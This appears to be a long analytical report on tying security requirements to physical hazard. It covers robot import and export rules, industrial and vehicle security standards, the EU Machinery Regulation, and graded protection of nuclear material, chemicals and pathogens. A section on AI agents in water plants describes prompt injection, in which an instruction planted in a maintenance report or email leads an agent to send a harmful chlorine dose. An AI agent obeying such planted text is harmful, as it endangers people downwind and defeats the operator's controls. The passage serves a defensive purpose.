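Weight is the only physical quantity with a threshold in the FCC's definition, and that threshold is low, at 4.4 pounds. At the connection speed of 200 kilobits per second, a robot can send about 2 gigabytes a day, enough for maps, audio and compressed video. The definition therefore identifies robots that could spy or take remote orders, but it doesn't rank them by the harm they could do. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that the definition covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers. It excludes industrial arms that stay in one place. A vacuum with 0.2 J of kinetic energy is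 therefore on the list, while an arm that swings a 100 kg car part at 2 m/s, with 200 J in the load alone, is not.

That choice is easier to defend when the concern is what attackers have already done. In their finding, the agencies cite the exposure of thousands of household robots, revealed in early 2026. K&L Gates adds a September 2025 exploit that reportedly affected Unitree robots. It let an attacker take over one robot and scan for others nearby, which suggests an attack could spread. If so, the number of robots would matter more than the energy of any one of them.

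The definition's scope is somewhat uncertain. K&L Gates suggests that some automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around warehouses, may fall outside it. But Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) counts them as covered, and the FCC has since granted exemptions for such vehicles, which would be unnecessary if the listing did not apply.

The listing bars robots based on where they are made and doesn't grade their power or security. A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is made in the United States and, in general, American components make up more than 65% of its component cost. Morrison Foerster and Fenwick both report that this threshold will rise to 75% in 2029. The company's nationality doesn't matter. If an American firm built the same humanoid in Ohio and in Ontario, with enough American parts to meet the threshold, only the Ontario version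 would be on the list, although both would have 70 J of energy and the same software flaws.

According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops can keep selling robot models the agency approved earlier, owners can keep using them, and the listing doesn't affect federal purchases. Fenwick notes that a waiver allows software updates for these robots until at least January 1, 2029. Without the waiver, the listing would have blocked security patches.

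A company can ask the Department of War for an exemption, which the FCC calls a Conditional Approval. It has to disclose its ownership, suppliers and components, and present a plan to move production to the United States. K&L Gates describes the process as closer to a manufacturing commitment than to a technical security audit. According to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026), the first approvals went in September to the Swedish company Husqvarna, for lawn mowers, and the Indian company ANSCER, for warehouse robots. Neither approval expires as long as the company follows its plan and passes updated vetting.

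The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, which supports the listing, argues that it mainly protects Americans and critical infrastructure but also gives American robot makers a protected market in which to compete. These aims can conflict when a foreign robot is safer than its American rival, because a rule based on origin leaves buyers with the less safe one.

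### China's export licences

China's export controls on advanced robots use many more measurements than the FCC does. Announcement No. 63, which the commerce ministry and the customs agency issued on November 30, 2026, requires exporters of certain legged robots to have a licence starting December 29. It sets separate thresholds for robots that walk on feet and robots with wheels on their legs.

| Property | Robots with feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
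|---|---|---|
| Weight at rated load | 80 kg with batteries or 65 kg without | Same |
| Stable operation | At 55°C or hotter, or −30°C or colder | Same |
| Communication | Radio or satellite | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Range | 15 km | 25 km |
| Longest jump | 60 cm | 100 cm |
| Highest climb | 30 cm | 80 cm |

A robot that reaches any one threshold needs a licence. "Radio" probably means a dedicated radio set. If it included ordinary Wi-Fi, nearly every legged robot would need a licence and the other thresholds would have little effect.

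These figures measure where a robot can go and what conditions it can survive. A 15 kg robot dog running at 20 km/h has only about 230 J of kinetic energy, but it needs a licence because it is fast. These criteria fit the Chinese commerce ministry's stated concern about military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, for which a robot has to cross rough ground (Global Times, *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots, related software, technologies*, 2026).

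Finished two-legged robots are generally exempt, unless someone could assemble them into a controlled robot. AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* attributes the exemption to humanoids' limited military potential and cites Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, as saying that four-legged robots usually move better outdoors. That advantage may shrink, as *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's defence industry was speeding up research on military humanoids that can move, climb and handle objects.

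The exemption would be a mistake in a security grade. A humanoid with working hands can open the chlorine valve, while a robot dog without an arm usually can't, even if it runs ten times as fast. An export rule aimed at armies and a security rule aimed at intruders need different measures because they are meant to prevent different harms.

China also controls some of the parts and knowledge that go into these robots. A joint designed for a controlled robot needs a licence if it produces more than 200 newton-metres of torque and more than 100 per kilogram of its own weight. At the end of a half-metre leg, 200 newton-metres could lift about 40 kg. Four kinds of software and ten kinds of technology for all types of legged robots, including humanoids, also need licences. The technologies include those for dexterous hands and for groups of robots that work together. These categories have no numerical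 thresholds, perhaps because there is no agreed measure of dexterity. Motion-control technology for basic research is exempt.

The announcement addresses two kinds of evasion that are also a problem for the data thresholds. An exporter can't avoid the rule by shipping a robot in pieces, because the controls cover legged robots that can be combined or separated into controlled ones. If a robot falls just short of a threshold, the exporter must write its exact figures on the customs form, and customs officers can hold the shipment while they question them. A company can still design a robot to reach 19 km/h, but officials will know how many such robots it exports.

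The controls may affect few of the robots China exports. Ma notes in HeadTopics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs* that many of Unitree's four-legged robots are small research models that probably don't need a licence.

The table applies the two definitions to some typical machines, assuming that each has a camera and a fast network connection.

| Machine | Kinetic energy | On the FCC's list if foreign-made and new | Needs a Chinese export licence as a legged robot |
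|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum, 4 kg | 0.2 J | Yes | No |
| Humanoid, 35 kg | 70 J | Yes | Generally no |
| Fixed factory arm with a 100 kg load | At least 200 J | No | No |
| Four-legged robot, 60 kg, 22 km/h | About 1,100 J | Yes | Yes, because of its speed |
| Connected car, 1,800 kg | About 200,000 J | No, a separate rule applies | No |

Neither China nor the United States requires stronger security for a more powerful robot. An exporter with a Chinese licence can ship a robot with a default password, and a company that builds robots in Ohio can sell one like it in the United States without violating the FCC's listing. Turning a rating of physical power into required controls takes a different kind of rule, such as IEC 62443, the main series of security standards for industrial control systems.

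## Turning physical hazard into cybersecurity requirements

Engineers in several industries already base security requirements on physical hazards. Plant operators use IEC 62443, vehicle makers use two engineering standards backed by a United Nations regulation, and makers of industrial machines must meet new European rules from January 2027. In each case, someone works out what an intruder could make the equipment do and then decides how hard it should be for the intruder to do it. These methods suit machines with a fixed job better than machines that learn or take instructions in everyday language.

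### Zones and target levels in a plant

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the 62443 series of security standards for the computers that run pumps, valves and motors. At a water plant that uses such computers to dose chlorine, the operator would divide the equipment into zones, which are groups of assets with similar risks, and list the communication paths between them, known as conduits. The office computers, control room, dosing controllers and emergency shutdown system might each form a zone. According to *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443*, a guide from the security company Dragos, a rough risk assessment comes first and shows where to draw the zones. A detailed assessment then gives each zone a target security level.

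The levels rank attackers, much as RAND's levels for model weights do. Requirements, such as the rules for logging in, get stricter with each level.

| Level | Attacker the zone should withstand | Rule for logging in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who breaks the rules casually or by accident | Everyone must log in |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means and general skills | Each person has a separate account |
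| 3 | A sophisticated attacker with moderate resources who knows industrial systems | Also a second proof of identity when connecting from an untrusted network |
| 4 | A similar attacker with large resources and strong motivation | A second proof of identity on every network |

The series does not prescribe a method for deriving a security level from a hazard. Cisco's *IoT Security Lab* notes that plants already rate production risks by the injuries, deaths and pollution they could cause, and have to extend this practice to cyberattacks. In the water plant, an intruder in the office zone could delay invoices, so level 1 or 2 may be enough. An intruder in the dosing zone could release chlorine gas over the neighbourhood, which might interest an extortionist or a hostile state, so the operator might choose level 3. A personal reference site, *IEC 62443*, gives level 2 as the target for most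 industrial zones and level 3 for some safety-critical ones. Even with this rule of thumb, two plants with the same hazard can choose different levels.

The operator doesn't have to apply one level to everything in a zone. IEC groups its technical requirements under seven headings, and the operator can set a target for each. The next step is to compare the targets with the equipment's capability level, the highest level it can reach when someone sets it up properly. For an ageing set of dosing controllers, the comparison might look like this:

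| Requirement | Target | Capability | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify users | 3 | 1 | A login gateway in front of the controllers |
| Limit what each user can do | 3 | 2 | Separate accounts for reading and changing doses |
| Keep software and commands unaltered | 3 | 2 | An independent check of each dose command |
| Keep data secret | 1 | 1 | None needed |
| Restrict data flow between zones | 3 | 3 | None needed |
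| Detect and respond to events | 2 | 1 | A monitoring device on the network |
| Keep the system available | 3 | 3 | None needed |

Operators often can't replace old controllers quickly, so the protective measures around them are very important. After installation, the operator also has to check what security level the zone achieves, because a controller capable of level 3 offers little protection if it still has its default password.

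Under FIPS 200's high-water mark rule, the need to protect chlorine commands from alteration would raise the whole system's grade. IEC's seven separate targets let the operator spend less on keeping the readings confidential, since they are hardly secret, and more on protecting the valves.

The personal reference site also warns against confusing security levels with safety integrity levels, which also run from 1 to 4. A safety integrity level measures how rarely a protective system fails on its own. An emergency shutdown system at safety level 3 should fail less than once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it, but that figure no longer holds if an intruder can log in and disable the system.

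### AI agents that run plant equipment

Suppose the water plant adds an AI agent that reads the sensors and adjusts the chlorine dose. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), published in December by nine agencies from seven countries, gives advice on such systems. Operational technology is equipment that monitors or controls physical processes.

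The agencies use the Purdue model, which numbers the layers of a plant network from sensors and motors at level 0 to business computers at levels 4 and 5. A device's level describes its place in the network and doesn't measure its security. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, for example to spot a failing pump. Large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

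The agencies are firmest about language models. Because these can invent plausible but false information, the agencies conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant. Their other advice includes:

- pushing data out to the AI, so that it has no standing connection into the control network
- limiting active control by AI unless a person is involved in the decision
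- setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation
- logging the AI under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's
- asking vendors for terms that let the operator switch AI features off

In the water plant, the agent could have its own zone and receive copies of the sensor readings. It would send each proposed dose through a single conduit, where a simple program rejects any dose outside limits set by the plant's chemists and an operator approves the rest. An intruder who took over the agent could cause a wrong dose only within those limits.

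Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, and that false alarms distract operators. They advise comparing the number of false alarms an AI system raises with the number of real events. Suppose one reading in 10,000 is dangerous, and a model flags 99% of dangerous readings and 1% of normal ones. It raises about 100 false alarms for every correct one. An operator who has dismissed 100 of them may dismiss the next alarm without reading it.

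The advice is voluntary and ungraded, so the same recommendations apply to a bottling line and a chlorine store. The agencies also note that international technical standards for AI mostly address ordinary computer systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards plants require. An operator who wants graded requirements has to combine this advice with IEC 62443.

The IEC approach leaves a gap for AI agents. Its requirements deal largely with who may send a command and whether anyone has altered it. An agent with valid credentials and unaltered software can still send a harmful command because it read an instruction that an attacker planted in a maintenance report. The agencies list this attack, called prompt injection, among the risks of AI in plants. Raising the agent's zone from level 2 to level 3 would do little to stop it if the report arrives through an approved channel.

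An agent can also connect zones that the operator meant to keep apart. If it reads office email and adjusts the dose, a stranger could affect the valves by email, through a route that may be missing from the operator's list of conduits. The operator could treat every source of text the agent reads as a conduit, and place the agent in the most dangerous zone it can command. A walking inspection robot connects zones physically, because it carries its radio and gripper from one to the next.

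### Rating accidents and attacks on vehicles

Carmakers rate hazards with ISO 26262, a standard for faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers score each hazardous event on severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones). Exposure runs from E1 (a very rare driving situation) to E4 (a common one). Controllability runs from C1 (almost anyone could avoid the harm) to C3 (few people could). The standard combines the scores in a lookup table that is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, which has the strictest development rules. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

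A brake fault that would kill someone only in a very rare situation, such as a steep descent on fresh ice, scores S3, E1 and C3, a total of 7, and gets level A. But an attacker who can disable the brakes remotely can wait for those conditions, so exposure no longer depends on chance. Setting it to 4 raises the total to 10 and the level to D. A rating for accidents can therefore badly understate the danger from an attack on the same brakes.

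ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is the corresponding standard for vehicle cybersecurity. Engineers list the ways someone could attack a vehicle and rate the damage each could do to safety, money, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety ratings use the severity classes of ISO 26262. Engineers also rate how feasible each attack is. One method in the standard adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attack needs. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

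An example matrix in the standard combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5.

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The manufacturer then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept each risk. For each risk it chooses to reduce, it sets a security goal and derives controls from that goal.

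### A threat analysis for a delivery robot

Suppose a 50 kg robot delivers groceries along pavements at 6 km/h. It streams video to a control centre, where a remote driver takes over when it gets stuck. At that speed it has only about 70 J of kinetic energy, but it could still kill someone by rolling into the path of a cyclist.

In one attack, an intruder exploits a flaw in the remote driving service and steers the robot into the road. In another, the intruder finds a web page that shows the live camera feed without a password, as researchers found with Unitree's Go1. The points below are judgements a careful team might make.

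| What the attack needs | Remote steering | Camera feed |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month (4) | Up to a week (1) |
| Expertise | Expert (6) | Proficient (3) |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted (3) | Public (0) |
| Access | Easy (1) | Unlimited (0) |
| Equipment | Standard (0) | Standard (0) |
| **Total** | **14, medium feasibility** | **4, high feasibility** |

Each attack then gets a separate risk value for each kind of damage.

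| Damage | Remote steering | Camera feed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Severe, risk 4 | Negligible, risk 1 |
| Money | Moderate, risk 2 | Negligible, risk 1 |
| Operation | Major, risk 3 | Negligible, risk 1 |
| Privacy | Negligible, risk 1 | Major, risk 4 |

The steering attack reaches a risk of 4 because it can kill, although it is harder to carry out. The leak injures nobody, but it also reaches 4 because it is easy. If the team recorded only the highest value, it would know that the robot needed serious protection but not which kind.

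The two attacks call for different controls. To protect the steering, the company could give each remote driver a hardware key and make the robot reject any command without a fresh signature from one of these keys. If an expert then needed up to six months to break in, the time score would rise from 4 to 17 and the total to 27. Feasibility would fall to very low and the safety risk to 2.

The company could require a login for the camera, which might raise the total from 4 to 14 and reduce the privacy risk to 3. Having the robot blur faces and house numbers would reduce the impact from major to moderate. Both measures together would reduce the privacy risk to 2. Blurring would not protect the steering, and the web page would stay open if the company only gave drivers hardware keys.

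An intruder watching the live camera feed could see when a cyclist was approaching, so securing the feed also makes the steering attack harder to time. If the remote driver steers by the video, an intruder who replaces it with false images could cause a crash. The camera therefore needs separate ratings for leaks and forgery, and only forgery has a high safety rating.

Other parts of a robot need their own ratings. *Cybersecurity and Embodiment Integrity for Modern Robots* (Giaretta and Loutfi, 2024) describes hypothetical attacks on two robots. Switching off a wheeled robot's arm stops it from picking things up but adds no risk of collision, while tampering with its wheel motors may cause a crash. On a humanoid, an attacker could slow the gyroscope's updates just enough to make the robot fall, which is harder to detect than switching the sensor off. The paper also points out that owners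 can build and rebuild modular robots from standard parts, which makes their security difficult to assess in advance.

These scores are less precise than they look. The steering attack's 14 points put it on the boundary between medium and high feasibility. If someone published a tool that let a proficient attacker do an expert's work, the total would fall to 11 and the safety risk would rise to 5, with no change to the robot. A team therefore has to repeat the analysis as attackers' tools improve.

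The method also undercounts some harm. It rates damage to road users, so it may leave out harm to a resident the robot films through a bedroom window. The standard's example impact scales describe harm to individuals and do not rise with fleet size. A company that runs 500 robots from one server should therefore rate an attack on the server separately.

### Making security a condition of approval

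A carmaker can't sell a new model in countries that apply UN Regulation 155 unless an approval authority has checked its cybersecurity. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the security company VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. VicOne says manufacturers widely use ISO/SAE 21434 to meet it.

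The current text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), requires two checks. First, the manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find, rate and treat risks from the time a vehicle type is designed until the last vehicle is off the road. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. Second, the authority reviews the manufacturer's risk assessment for each vehicle type and tests a vehicle to see whether the documented protections are in place.

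The regulation has no security levels and instead requires "proportionate" protections against the risks that the manufacturer has identified, and any listed measures relevant to those risks. Authorities concentrate their tests on the risks that the manufacturer rated high, so a manufacturer that rates a risk too low also reduces the chance that anyone will test for it. The regulation limits this problem by attaching a list of threats that every manufacturer must consider, and by requiring authorities to share their assessment methods so that authorities in other countries can comment.

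Only vehicle manufacturers can get this approval. They have to pass security requirements on to suppliers that could introduce a risk, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency. A carmaker that buys its driving model from an AI company would therefore be accountable for that company's security.

Regulation 155 covers motorcycles, cars, buses, trucks and trailers, so it probably doesn't cover the pavement robot. Its threat list would still help the robot's maker, because it includes abuse of servers by company staff, manipulation of remote-control functions, forged software updates and interference with sensors. But the list's privacy entry covers only the owner's information, such as identity, payment details and location, while a delivery robot mostly films other people.

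Both the standards and the regulation fit learning systems poorly. ISO 26262 starts from a list of functions and the ways each can fail, but a learned vision system can mistake a child for a shadow even when every part works as designed, and nobody can list all such mistakes beforehand. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with harm that occurs without a fault, but it relies on engineers to find the dangerous situations. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to consider relevant risks beyond its list, but the list includes no attack on a learned model, such as a sign painted to mislead it.

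Updates are another difficulty. The manufacturer must notify the authority of any change that affects a vehicle type's cybersecurity, and the authority decides whether to do another assessment. This works for a redesigned radio but less well for a driving model that the company retrains every month, because nobody can tell from the size of a change to the model how it will respond to a new attack.

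### The EU's rule against corruption of machines

European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027. It covers most machines with powered moving parts, including factory robots and probably the delivery robot, but excludes cars and trucks. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III, "Protection against corruption", contains these main duties:

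- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that safety depends on, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption.
- The machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely.
- The machine must record evidence of any intervention in its software or settings, whether legitimate or not.

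Section 1.2.1 adds that control systems must, where appropriate to the risks, withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" to cause a hazard. It also requires manufacturers to enable logs of such interventions, and of later versions of safety software, for five years. VicOne's *When AI Moves* applies these sections to the 2025 Unitree exploit, which worked through the robots' wireless setup feature. A flaw like that one could put a manufacturer in breach of the regulation even if its product passed every mechanical test.

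These duties protect only what matters for health and safety. They would cover a factory arm's force and speed limits, but not a camera feed used only to let a manager watch the floor. A leak of that feed would therefore fall under laws such as the GDPR.

Section 1.1.9 has no grades either, and what counts as adequate protection depends on the manufacturer's own assessment of how likely and severe an injury would be. The regulation requires an independent body to assess a short list of machine categories, while manufacturers assess the rest themselves. To decide what goes on the list, the European Commission considers how severe and reversible the injuries would be, how many people could suffer them, and how often people are exposed to the danger. These criteria resemble a scale of physical capacity, but the regulation uses them to decide which machines need an outside check, not how secure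 a machine must be.

The list includes systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. If a warehouse robot relies on such a system to detect people and stop, an independent body must assess that system. If a learned model chooses the robot's movements but an ordinary laser scanner stops it, the manufacturer can generally do its own assessment. This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep machine learning out of the emergency stop. But the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so a manufacturer could argue that a model trained once and frozen before sale doesn't count.

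The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, added cybersecurity requirements where security affects robot safety. Robot makers and installers have to consider whether unauthorised access could create a hazard and, if so, protect against it. The revision also sorts robots into two classes by mass, force and speed, and links the classes to requirements for safety functions. A regulator could use the same classes to set minimum security levels, for example IEC level 2 for the weaker class and level 3 for the stronger one.

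The European rules for AI in machines are still changing. Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation together created tangled requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) responded to such complaints. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a French analysis, explains that the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk AI no longer apply separately to machinery. An unofficial copy of the new regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), shows that the Commission must instead add AI requirements to Annex III. Before the final vote, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected manufacturers to rely in the meantime on standards developed for the AI Act. Manufacturers may therefore have to comply in January 2027 without settled AI requirements specific to machinery.

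### Machines with no fixed task

The Machinery Regulation requires that an autonomous machine with self-evolving behaviour never act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A manufacturer can easily define these for a welding arm. But a humanoid robot that takes spoken instructions gets its task from whoever is speaking, and it uses the same skills to fetch a box of screws as to fetch a canister of solvent. If the manufacturer defines the task as "general assistance", the rule forbids almost nothing, and the risk assessment has to cover nearly any task the robot could be given. Defining the task narrowly gives up the flexibility that customers are paying for.

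The regulation's rules on changes after sale have a similar weakness. Someone who alters a machine in a way the manufacturer didn't plan, so that it creates a new hazard and needs new guards or other protection, takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A factory that retrains its humanoid to use a circular saw could take on these duties. A worker who hands the robot a saw and tells it to cut a plank creates the same hazard but probably hasn't modified the machine in the legal sense.

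It is easier to limit a humanoid's movements than the purposes they serve. A separate controller that the AI model can't change could cap the humanoid's speed and grip force and keep it out of the chlorine room. Engineers could then rate the worst action physically possible within those limits, without predicting every prompt. They would repeat the rating whenever someone gave the robot a new tool, permission or work area. A worst-case rating will often be too high for a robot that mostly carries boxes, but its owner can lower the rating by tightening the limits.

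## Physical protection of nuclear material, chemicals and pathogens

Governments graded physical security by possible harm long before hijacked robots were a concern. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, first published its advice on guarding nuclear material in the 1970s. The fifth revision, *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), is still current. The agency has begun to update it, according to *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The United States later built similar schemes for dangerous chemicals and pathogens.

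### Nuclear categories

The IAEA sorts nuclear material by its quantity and by how easily someone could make a bomb from it. For uranium, how easily depends mostly on enrichment, the share that is the isotope uranium-235, which is 0.7% in nature. The table gives the limits for material that has not been in a reactor. The uranium figures count only the uranium-235.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
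|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

IAEA inspectors treat 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Category I, the strictest level of protection, begins at a quarter of that amount for plutonium and a fifth for uranium, which leaves a margin.

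Category III material needs an area with controlled access, a way to detect intruders, and enough guards to act on an alarm. Category II material belongs in a protected area with a barrier and sensors around it, a permanently staffed alarm station, and searches of people and vehicles. Category I material belongs in an inner area inside the protected one, in a hardened store that staff lock and alarm when they leave. Nobody should work there unobserved, which often means a two-person rule. The operator should also test the protection system every year, including with mock attacks.

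Spent fuel that was in Category I or II before it entered a reactor may drop one category while its radiation exceeds 1 gray per hour at one metre, because handling it would injure a thief. The radiation protects the fuel less than this suggests. Ten minutes at that dose rate gives about 0.17 gray, well below the level that causes radiation sickness, and a thief who expects to die may not care about the dose.

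The IAEA grades sabotage separately from theft, by the radiation that an attacker could release, because a saboteur can contaminate a region without removing any material. Where theft and sabotage call for different measures, the stricter one applies, much as in the high-water mark rule.

US rules also deal with mixtures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates a weighted total for highly enriched uranium, plutonium and uranium-233, a bomb material bred from thorium:

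total = grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of plutonium + grams of uranium-233)

A store of nuclear material is in Category I if its weighted total is 5,000 grams or more. Each gram of plutonium counts as 2.5 grams, so a store with 3 kg of uranium-235 and 1 kg of plutonium reaches 5,500 grams, although either material alone would be in Category II. The Justice Department's data rule does not use weights and applies the lowest threshold to a mixed dataset.

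The IAEA's document is advisory, but other rules give it legal force. The binding Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material adopted an earlier version of its category table, according to Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). The United States also requires countries that receive its nuclear exports to provide protection at least comparable to the document's fifth revision, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule.

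### The design-basis threat and the cyber duty

A design-basis threat is an official description of the attacker that a site must be able to defeat. The NRC has one for sabotage and another for theft of Category I quantities. Both describe well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die and who carry automatic weapons and explosives. They may have help from an insider and may also launch cyberattacks. The NRC keeps the number of attackers and the details of their equipment secret. Its inspectors stage mock assaults on power plants to see whether the guards can stop them.

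Every US nuclear power plant, whatever its size, must be able to withstand the same specified attacker, called the design-basis threat, whereas RAND's tiers for model weights offer a choice of five attackers. The eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* requires each plant to give "high assurance" that it can resist cyberattacks up to the design-basis threat. The rule covers safety, security and emergency systems, along with any support equipment whose compromise would harm them. A robot that patrolled a plant's fence would probably count as a security system, and the plant would have to evaluate each change to the robot's software before installing it. The rule also makes the cyber programme part of physical protection, so that guards and network engineers work to a single plan.

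The nuclear industry has argued that the NRC's cybersecurity requirements are too broad. In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, asked the NRC to limit them to digital assets that could cause damage to the reactor core or sabotage of spent fuel. The NRC's *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* records that the agency refused. A newer, optional rule for plants licensed under a different part of the code comes closer to a graded requirement. It calls for a cybersecurity programme "commensurate with the potential consequences" of an attack, and "reasonable" rather than high assurance that the programme works, according to the text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*.

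Fences and login rules do less to stop people who already have access. According to NTI, insiders took part in nearly every theft or act of sabotage at a nuclear site for which details are known. In 2014, someone with access to the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium sabotaged it by draining the oil from its turbine. Investigators never identified the person, but they found that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Belgium responded with more surveillance and wider use of two-person and three-person rules. NTI wants the revised IAEA document to recommend an insider threat programme in every country or at every site.

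### Chemicals: four tiers and a lapsed law

The US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007, applied graded security to ordinary businesses. Any site that held more than a threshold quantity of one of about 300 listed chemicals had to report it to the Department of Homeland Security, as NAM's *DHS Says Congress Should Restore Chemicals Program* describes. The threshold depended on the kind of attack. For chlorine, it was 2,500 pounds (about 1,100 kg) for a release on site but 500 pounds (about 230 kg) for theft, because a thief can take a few cylinders to a crowded place.

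The department scored each reporting site on threat, vulnerability and consequence, then either released it from further duties or put it in one of four high-risk tiers, with Tier 1 the highest, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. About 3,200 sites were in a tier in 2023, Kinnard and Santana of the Associated Press reported. Each needed a security plan that met 18 performance standards, which were stricter for higher tiers. The standards included controlling access, delaying intruders, protecting computers, responding to attacks and checking staff.

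The standards specified the results required and let each site choose its methods. Scott Jensen of the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, praised this flexibility in comments to 3E, a company that advises on chemical rules. An article in HSToday, written from the agency's point of view, claims that regulated sites improved their security by nearly 60% on average. This figure is the regulator's assessment of its own programme and does not measure how many attacks the improvements prevented.

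CFATS had a large gap even at its strongest, because Congress exempted public water systems. It would not have covered the chlorine at the water plant with the AI dosing agent, but it would have covered the same cylinders in a private warehouse, where they would pose the same danger to people living downwind.

The law expired on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. He argued that "every company has a self-incentive to protect hazardous chemicals", according to Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023). Companies do have that incentive, but under Gordon and Loeb's model it is too small when most of the victims would be neighbours. In 2025, 89 million people lived or worked near a US site with high-risk chemicals, according to *Chemical Security* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's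 auditors.

More than three years later, the programme has not returned. GAO found that chemical security staff at CISA, the agency in charge, fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The 2026 budget plan also eliminated ChemLock, the voluntary programme CISA had pointed companies to instead, according to the trade blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026).

Site owners told GAO that the worst loss was staff vetting. CFATS required checks of identity, criminal history, the right to work, and ties to terrorism. An employer can arrange the first three, but only the government can search its terrorist watchlist. CISA was checking about 9,000 names a month in 2023 and had found "more than 10" people with possible ties over the life of the programme. Matches were therefore very rare, and some of those people may have been innocent. But the checks may also have deterred people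 from applying, and a single insider at a chlorine store could do enormous damage. GAO recommends a voluntary vetting service.

In November 2026 police found a bomb at an ethanol plant in Peoria, Illinois, and about 5,000 people had to leave the area. Prosecutors charged a man with sending the plant a threat that day, and news organisations identified him as an employee. Chemical Processing's *BioUrja Employee Indicted After Bomb Found at Illinois Plant* (2026) cites reports that he had a burglary conviction. If so, an ordinary criminal record check could have revealed it. The case provides little evidence about the watchlist, and it is unclear whether CFATS would have covered the plant.

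### Pathogens: why small quantities count

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers several dozen dangerous viruses, bacteria, fungi and toxins. A laboratory that holds one must register, keep an inventory, allow access only to people who have passed an FBI check, and get approval before sending a sample elsewhere.

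The programme exempts small quantities of toxins because toxins do not reproduce. A researcher may hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1 gram of ricin without coming under it. Living agents have no such exemption, because anyone with the right skills can grow a few cells of anthrax into kilograms.

The most dangerous agents, including anthrax, Ebola virus and smallpox, are in Tier 1, which requires:

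- at least three barriers between the public and the agent
- an intrusion alarm whenever nobody is in the laboratory
- guards or police who can arrive within 15 minutes, or barriers that hold until they do
- an assessment of each person's suitability before access, and continued monitoring afterwards, with staff expected to report concerns about themselves and colleagues

The staff rules reflect incidents such as the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory sent them, but he died before a trial.

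### Delay, detection and response

The three schemes use different measures of danger but similar protection.

| | Nuclear material | Chemicals under CFATS | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
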